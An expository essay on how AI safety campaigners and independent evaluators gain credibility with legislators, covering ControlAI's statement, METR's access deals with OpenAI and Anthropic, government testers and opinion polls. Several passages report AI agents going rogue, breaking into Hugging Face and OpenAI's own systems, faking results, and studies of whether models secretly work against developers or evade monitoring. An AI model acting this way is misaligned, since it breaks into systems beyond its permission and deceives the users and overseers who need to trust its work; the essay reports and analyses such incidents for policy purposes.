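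Timing may explain some of the disagreement. The Center's experience dates from 2023 to 2025, before the incidents and resignations of 2026 made drastic proposals more familiar. A group could test this by giving similar offices the same briefing, asking half to support audits and half to support a ban, and counting how many in each half want a second meeting. On the present evidence, groups have little reason to avoid the word "extinction", at least in Britain, but the Center's warning about opening with a ban in Congress still applies. Both camps could use García Martínez's advice on compromise, which is to decide which parts of a policy are essential and give way on the rest. For example, someone who wants a price on carbon might accept either a tax or tradable permits.

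### What a signature says about belief

García Martínez judges success by actions that take some effort or risk, such as making an introduction, offering to sponsor an event or signing the statement, rather than by politeness. Signatures can also show differences between politicians that don't appear in their votes. mySociety's *New to TheyWorkForYou*, about a website that tracks what MPs do, explains that MPs in the same party mostly vote alike because the party instructs them. The site therefore began listing the motions and open letters each MP had signed, as signals of their values and interests.

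Signing ControlAI's statement commits a politician to very little, however. The sentence about extinction only reports what experts and executives have said, so someone who thought they were wrong could still sign it honestly. Signatories do assert that superintelligence would compromise security, but not how likely anyone is to build it. When ControlAI announced Lord Goldsmith's support, it said he was acknowledging the extinction threat posed by AI, which goes further than the statement does.

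The early signatures are probably better evidence of belief than the later ones, because the first few politicians to sign risked looking foolish. When the ninetieth signed, 89 colleagues already had, and some of them may have recommended it. Politicians who sign because a trusted colleague did add little independent judgement, like the executives in the earlier example who all relied on the same essay.

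What people do after signing is more informative. The assessment counts 20 public statements about extinction risk that came out of ControlAI's briefings, so at most 16% of signatories made one. A few politicians have gone well beyond the statement. A former Defence Secretary argued for a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

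It is harder to know what these politicians would have thought without ControlAI. The assessment admits that press coverage might have persuaded some of them anyway, but argues that ControlAI must have been the main cause because only British politicians have spoken out like this. That inference is reasonable, but Britain also hosted the first AI safety summit and set up one of the first AI safety institutes, so its politicians may have been unusually ready to listen.

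Supporters can also want different things. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer leading the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that companies were racing towards something that could threaten humanity's existence. She called this a "far more existential risk" than Britain's complete dependence on American and Chinese models. Her idea of success started with serious investment in British AI and also included official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails. A government could make that investment without acting on superintelligence.

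## Testing and scientific reports as a source of authority

Evaluators can bring legislators findings of their own, while campaigners can mostly only pass on what experts and companies have already made public. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, believed the incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies report such incidents only if they choose to. The records and the unreleased models belong to the companies, and governments have few people who could interpret them. A small nonprofit that gets access to them for a few days can end up knowing more than the officials responsible for AI.

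METR, whose president testified to the Senate about the break-in, has built its reputation this way. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, partly because she thought somebody neutral should be testing AI models. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that in 2024 METR had only 20 employees but had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, become a partner of the British government and been mentioned in a public statement by Barack Obama. METR gained this recognition before it had reliable methods. Its early tests were informal pilots, and its first experiments on GPT-4 did not cover the final version.

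Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The companies had a say in what METR could disclose, but METR wrote that they had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

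### What each side wants

Evaluators need access to a company's models, internal records and staff, and the company wants an outsider to vouch for it without making its secrets public. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can look at that material and publish their conclusions instead.

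In return, the evaluator has to keep secrets, and a leak could end the arrangement. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. METR admitted in its *Updates* in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

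Governments want findings they can act on, but they have set few binding conditions. In the United States, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent evaluators, but each company can choose its evaluator and negotiate the terms.

Access to companies and official recognition also reinforce each other. To explain why METR is influential, The Decoder listed its pilot projects with five AI companies, its work with the British institute and its technical help to the European AI Office. Government ties make METR a more credible reviewer for a company to invite. Company access gives METR findings that interest governments, so an evaluator that lost its access would soon have less to tell officials.

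### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first offered them two days, starting on 29 July, and then asked them back twice. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. The incident had lasted two months, but OpenAI limited the investigation to part of the agents' activity in one week.

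OpenAI eventually gave the researchers more than 1,000 extremely long transcripts. They stayed until ten each night but still could not read everything, and they relied on AI models for much of the analysis. Wijk told reporters that these models were very credulous and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning.

METR's 91-page account was still the most comprehensive one available. But Cotra said the team learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on its last day in the building. If OpenAI had held to the original two days, the report Josh Hawley later cited in his letter would have lacked one of its main findings, and nobody outside OpenAI would have known it was missing. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said the investigation had arguably not covered the most important part of the incident, in which the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's 38-page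 report covered the full two months in less depth.

Another project that summer had more restrictive terms. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its own agents. OpenAI received 61 pages, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A legislator who read the summary could not tell how much OpenAI had removed.

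### Two arrangements at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 days of staff time, compared with at most 18 for the three researchers in OpenAI's offices.

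METR measured how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 on the company's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. It divided this rate by the rate between March 2024 and October 2025 and got 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which means the scores were rising almost twice as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

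METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, a figure that a campaigner looking for an alarming number could easily have quoted. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

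Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable concern for a company that wants the industry to slow down, though keeping the causes secret could also help Anthropic stay ahead of its competitors.

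Even so, METR's access revealed how close Anthropic's estimate was to a twofold speedup, which readers could not have learned from the company's publications. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. In the private version of the same document, it gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but a reader would probably have imagined a number well below 1.97.

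In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR may have hastened that announcement, though McCandlish had already promised an analysis of where the company stood.

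The second arrangement began in October, when Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. The six had no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of Anthropic's models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic worried that its model designs could leak because evaluators may also work for other developers. For similar reasons, even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported.

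Anthropic cannot veto what this team publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can object in public without revealing what the company removed. These terms are much better for METR than those of the acceleration study, so the six may not face redactions as heavy as those in November, and their first report will be better evidence of how much the company redacts.

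Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic describes its other partnerships as early and may widen them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI systems and how people test them, and Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally. OpenAI said the evaluators would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

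- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey.
- **Apollo Research** will have six people there for four months. They will examine whether a model could secretly work against its developers, and whether anybody would notice.
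- **Transluce** has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and both sides intend a longer study in 2027. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will help to monitor and debug training. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings, though it will publish some of them.

These details come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz welcomed the projects but thought they broke a promise. In September, Sam Altman had pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The new assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, described watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had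 already promised. The three had reason to be angry with OpenAI, but they had worked closely on the METR investigation and knew how such negotiations went.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI set out its right to redact confidential information and to ask for delays in publication. Donors pay for METR's work, while AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

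| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the scope | Who can redact | Who can delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's acceleration study, Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic gave free model use | Anthropic invited METR to study this subject | Anthropic, for anything non-public; METR may disclose that it did | Unclear |
| METR's six embedded staff, Anthropic | METR's donors | Broad, but Anthropic keeps some categories closed | Anthropic, in narrow categories; METR may object publicly | Unclear |
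| SecureBio, Anthropic | Unclear | One chapter of a company report | Anthropic must approve publication | Anthropic, by withholding approval |
| METR, OpenAI | METR's donors | Agreed jointly; METR sets priorities within one training run | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI may ask |
| Apollo Research, OpenAI | Unclear | Agreed jointly; four claims to test | OpenAI, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask |
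| Transluce, OpenAI | Unclear | Agreed jointly; OpenAI selects models and documents | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI may ask |
| Goodfire, OpenAI | Unclear | Agreed jointly | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI may ask |

A right to redact can also delay the report, since the evaluator has to wait while the company reads the draft. The delay matters if Congress is about to vote or the company is about to release the model.

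### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial part of this standard, since it took no payment for the acceleration study.

The consulting firm Accenture is a harder case. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its evaluation team may still want to keep that client happy. Goodfire's work also resembles ordinary contracting. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more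 than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

METR depends on companies mainly for access. In a footnote to its Hugging Face investigation, it thanked OpenAI and wrote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". By November 2026, it had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in just over a year. These repeated invitations are a sign of trust, but they also give METR access that it could lose if it offends Anthropic.

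METR's published reviews look less gentle than one would expect if it were protecting that relationship. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion about the risks of automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public version. The November review, with its finding about the early warning threshold, was also unwelcome. The main assessment may not have been, because news that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast could have pleased investors as well as frightened the public, two weeks before the company's shares began trading. These cases count in METR's favour, though they don't show whether an evaluator avoided some questions for fear of losing access.

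Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves each member of the evaluators' teams and chooses which employees they may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but the objection is sound because an evaluator can report honestly on everything it sees and still miss a problem if the company chose what to show it.

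Apollo's terms include a partial remedy. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers can at least learn that something is missing.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change its behaviour. Neither is true of Anthropic and METR, although METR can publish much more than bank examiners, whose findings are mostly confidential. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, pointed out that outside experts already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems,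 whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, gave the fullest defence of outside investigation in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that talk of "verifying" company claims is premature, because companies don't yet make claims about loss of control that are precise enough to verify. She wanted evaluators to gather new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they could judge its interpretation for themselves and tell competent evaluators from friendly ones.

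By that standard, METR's two best-known investigations differ sharply. Cotra admitted that the Hugging Face team had not shared its prompts or code, but thought a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as she could. The Anthropic assessment, published six weeks after her essay, gave readers a conclusion without most of the important evidence, and METR conceded that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. A legislator can reasonably cite the Hugging Face findings as documented facts about one week, but would do better to treat the doubling at Anthropic as a well-placed expert's opinion, with wide uncertainty.

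### Government testers

Governments have also tried to build this expertise themselves. The British and American AI safety institutes recruited from the small field that produced the nonprofits. The American institute's first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind.

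Such hiring gives outside groups someone in government who understands their results. But when an official from the AI safety community endorses a nonprofit from the same community, the endorsement is weaker evidence than it looks because it isn't fully independent.

Official partnerships vary in value. METR says it is partnering with the British institute and provides technical assistance to the European AI Office. It also belongs to the American institute's consortium, but membership of such a body is no sign that officials rely on a group's findings. More than 200 organisations, including the largest AI companies, belonged to the consortium when it began in 2024.

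In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, rather than bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tasks include testing for demonstrable risks to national security and assessing foreign AI systems. An evaluator that measures hacking ability fits both remits well. A group worried mainly about loss of control may find it harder to fit, particularly in Washington. But the British institute's work is still broader than its new name suggests. Five months after the change, it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

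Government backing hasn't given these institutes all the access they need. In April 2026 the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release and found a weakness in its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). METR's predecessor had faced a similar difficulty with GPT-4 three years earlier. OpenAI was also free to ignore the institute's findings. Government testers may have more skill and better security than a nonprofit, but they too depend on the company's goodwill while testing is voluntary.

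### The International AI Safety Report

Advocates who need a source both sides might accept can turn to the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned it to summarise the scientific evidence on advanced AI, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Independent experts write the report, 96 of them for the first edition. An advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD commented on drafts of that edition, but Bengio and the writers had the final say over the content. Britain's AI institute provides the secretariat.

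The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for the United Nations, has governments approve each line of its summary for policymakers. This is slow and lets any country fight over a word, but afterwards no government can easily disown the summary. The AI report skips this step, which avoids those fights but makes the report easier for governments to ignore.

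A campaigner can cite the report without asking a legislator to trust the campaigner, because it makes no policy recommendations and scientists with very different opinions contributed to it. But its neutrality lends credibility only to the claims it contains. The first edition described loss of control as a possible risk and added that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Advocates can fairly cite it to show that scientists take the possibility seriously, but not that most scientists expect a catastrophe or want superintelligence banned. A sceptical legislator may also notice that Bengio signed both the call for a pause and the extinction statement, which is a reason to look at what the other contributors accepted.

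The report also goes out of date quickly. In October 2025 Bengio and two colleagues explained, in an article listed in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, that AI was advancing too fast for an annual report and that they had needed to publish an early update. By 2026 some of the most important evidence, including the data behind METR's acceleration estimate, was not in any scientific literature the writers could review.

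### A conference as the voice of the field

Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) that policymakers still had no body responsible for establishing what the field agrees on, although researchers produce evidence and bodies such as Bengio's have begun to summarise it. He proposed that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, take on this role, starting with pilot projects that borrow from the IPCC. He thought the conference was the best candidate partly because the alternatives were weak.

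Bommasani rejected the objection that AI researchers disagree too much. Field's survey gives him some support, since most respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though many thought people overstate them. Researchers at a conference could usefully tell legislators both things. If Cross is right about cohesion, AI safety groups might benefit from a weaker statement than they would write themselves.

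Bommasani also answered the complaint that conferences should stay out of policy, but two other problems seem more serious. Many machine-learning researchers work for AI companies or hope to, so a legislator might distrust their consensus for the same reason they would distrust a company's own reassurances. Also, most of Field's respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, and a vote among people who haven't studied a question can measure opinion in the profession without settling who is right.

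## Opinion polls and constituents as evidence

A legislator who accepts everything in an evaluator's report may still want to know whether her voters care. A trade union can answer by counting its members in her district. Most AI safety organisations have few members, so they answer with emails from constituents and opinion polls.

### How a poll reaches a legislator

A group that wants a poll hires a polling firm and agrees on the questions with it. The firm asks a sample of people and weights their answers so that, for example, a shortage of young respondents doesn't distort the result. The group then chooses which results to publicise and how to describe them.

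ControlAI has done this at least twice with the British firm YouGov. In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reported that 78% of British voters wanted a global watchdog for AI and 60% wanted public policy to prevent superintelligence. In January 2025 YouGov questioned 2,344 British adults online. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results*, 87% supported a "safety regime" for AI development, 74% supported making the government's AI institute a regulator and 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. ControlAI called the results a "public mandate".

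The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, also uses YouGov and has publicised its results through journalists. In August 2023 it found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, as Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then discussed the poll in his newsletter. The institute gave its next poll exclusively to Vox, whose *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported that 63% of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. An exclusive gives a journalist a reason to write about a poll and lets the group pick a sympathetic outlet. Vox had published a long case for slowing down AI five months before the first poll.

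In private briefings, García Martínez tells British politicians about a poll in which 79% of the public supported creating an AI regulator and 87% supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. She says politicians have generally responded well to the poll, though some care about polls more than others. She sometimes also cites the AI Policy Institute's polls, although the respondents are Americans, who can't vote for British MPs.

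Her descriptions don't quite match ControlAI's results page, which uses the vaguer term "safety regime" for the 87% figure and omits the 79% figure. YouGov may have asked about several versions of each policy, so both accounts could be accurate. But the page doesn't include the questions, so a politician who looked it up could not tell what people had agreed to.

### What other pollsters find

Pollsters that do not campaign on AI find similar attitudes. In October 2026, 64% of American adults told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported a figure of 63% in February. A 2026 YouGov poll for The Economist found 71%, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans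 think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. A 2026 Gallup survey with Bentley University found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

Two other surveys covered policy. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports respondents' views on whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a poll in which voters had to choose between caution and keeping ahead of China.

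| Poll | When and whom | Choices offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | August 2023, 1,001 Americans | Slow AI development down, or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Fox News | December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026, 5,119 adults | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly, or not sure | 63%, 19%, 2% and 16% |
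| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | Government has done too little, about the right amount or too much to regulate AI | 68%, 22% and 8% |
| AP-NORC | October 2026, US adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |

So safety groups are right to tell legislators that most people want more caution. Even among Republicans, 58% told Annenberg that the government had done too little.

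The groups' evidence is weaker when they claim public support for a particular policy. Between 58% and 89% of British people support an independent AI regulator, depending on who asks and how. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)* reports the 58% figure, from a 2024–25 survey. According to TechRound, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that argues for stronger AI rules, found 89% support when it asked about a regulator with enforcement powers. ControlAI's 79% is well inside this range, so there's no sign that its poll was unusually slanted.

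American polls give advocates even more room to choose results that suit them. The AI Policy Institute found in 2023 that 82% of voters did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. But when Fox News asked who should oversee AI, the most common answer was the technology industry, at 28%, just ahead of state governments and Congress. A safety group could cite the first poll to argue that the public rejects self-regulation, and a company could cite the second to argue that the public prefers it.

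Polls on China conflict in a similar way. The AI Policy Institute tested five versions of the argument that America should build powerful AI before China does, and most voters rejected each one. But most of the 2,051 adults in a September 2026 CBS News poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. Someone could consistently want ordinary AI to continue and superintelligence never to arrive, so the CBS result doesn't contradict the finding that 63% wanted to prevent superintelligence. But it does make it risky for campaigners to say "the public wants a ban" without saying what the ban would cover.

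### How the question shapes the answer

In many advocacy polls, respondents hear a statement and say whether they agree. Some agree with almost any statement, perhaps out of politeness or because they haven't thought about it, a tendency pollsters call agreement bias.

Suppose 60% of people want compulsory safety tests for AI and 40% don't, but 15% of each group agree with whatever they hear. The statement "AI companies should have to pass safety tests" gets agreement from the 60% plus 15% of the other 40%, or 66%. The opposite statement gets 49%. The two figures add up to 115%, and the extra 15 points are the size of the bias. A pollster can measure it this way by giving each version to half the sample, but a client who wants a big number has no reason to pay for the second version.

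The size of agreement bias in real AI polls is hard to judge. In December 2025 the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, polled 1,800 registered voters, and 69% agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). Annenberg asked people to rate AI's effect on jobs from very positive to very negative, and 58% chose a negative answer. Agreement bias could explain some of that gap. But 63% of the Tech Oversight Project's respondents agreed that AI would expose young people to harmful content, almost the same as the 61% in Annenberg's poll who expected a negative effect on children's safety online.

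Some poll statements are so easy to agree with that a legislator learns little from the results. *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reported an overwhelming consensus in Europe and America that AI is "a technology that requires careful management", but people would also agree that fireworks require careful management.

Questions that mention a policy's benefit but not its drawback are a separate problem. Mentioning a drawback doesn't always reduce support. In late 2025, 89% of 1,928 British adults agreed that AI products should wait until someone had proved them safe, "even if this slows things down", according to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*. The Fox News question was fairer still, because it described an attractive alternative and didn't ask people to agree with a statement. Eight in ten still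 chose caution, which is probably the best single polling result a safety group could show a sceptical legislator.

Answers about extinction depend much more on how the question is asked. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. When YouGov asked people in 2023 to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, about 17% picked AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war. A campaigner could truthfully say that half of Americans see at least a 15% chance of extinction from AI, and a critic that five in six don't list it among the main threats.

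### Strong majorities and weak opinions

A respondent may give an opinion that they formed during the phone call. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reported that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October 2026, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. The gap between the two shifted by ten points, and firmly held views rarely move that much in a month. But if each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a shift of around eight points, so the real change may have been small.

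Annenberg has better evidence because it interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match in people's relative positions. That is moderate, but these opinions were about as stable as people's reports of how often they used AI, which had a correlation of 0.66. Annenberg didn't publish a figure for the regulation question, the one that matters most to safety groups.

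Even a stable opinion may not affect how anyone votes. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a group that studies how to build public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. How much voters care about an issue matters to a legislator because she is trying to work out which of her own votes will lose her support.

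In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 80,000 support a rule requiring safety tests, but only 3% of them, or 2,400, would change their vote over it. Another 15,000 oppose the rule because they think it threatens local jobs, and 20% of them, or 3,000, would change their vote. The remaining 5,000 have no opinion. The district's legislator would risk 3,000 votes by backing the rule and 2,400 by opposing it, so opposing it is safer for her even though 80% of her voters support it.

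Winning over all 5,000 undecided voters would add only 150 votes to the supporters' side, which is not enough. Raising the determined share of supporters from 3% to 4%, without changing anyone's mind, would add 800, and she would be safer backing the rule. When a large majority already agrees, a safety group gains more by making its supporters care than by finding new ones.

Unlike the legislator in this example, a real one has to guess how many people would change their vote, and another headline figure of 80% won't help her do that. A poll can still reassure a legislator who already wants to act that most of her voters won't mind, and it can give her a line for her speech.

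By 2026 one AI issue, data centres, provoked strong feelings. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys, and 44% were strongly opposed. By October data centres had become prominent in major midterm races. ControlAI's refusal to support a moratorium on them is consistent with its aims, but it keeps the group out of the AI dispute in which voters have shown the most determination.

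### Whom the public trusts on AI

Safety groups draw authority from scientists and chief executives, but much of the public distrusts the executives. In August 2026, a CNBC and Generation Lab survey asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted various technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. A majority said no for each leader, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*. About 76% distrusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei, compared with about 70% for Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, although Amodei has warned about AI more insistently than either.

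Some of those people had probably never heard of Amodei. The answers for Microsoft's Satya Nadella, the most trusted leader, were 35% yes and 65% no, with no share reported for "don't know". People can also distrust an executive's conduct and still believe him when he admits that his product is dangerous.

Scientists make better messengers, but trust in them varies. Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists (ScienceBlog, *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts*). The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that the two parties also differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, though AI itself is not a polarised issue. A Future of Life Institute survey (2025) asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. The top three answers were international scientific organisations, government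 regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. The institute campaigns for this kind of outside control, so its survey needs the same scrutiny as ControlAI's.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics often say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

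The researchers assigned participants to read five news headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read nothing. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk group's ratings differed from the control group's.

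| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
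| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 before adjustment, 0.67 after |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would meet that threshold by chance, so they adjusted their p-values upwards.

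Reading about existential risk made people somewhat more worried about it, by about 7% of the length of the five-point scale. It didn't consistently make them less worried about anything else. The only result that looks like distraction is the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger June experiment. In all conditions, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

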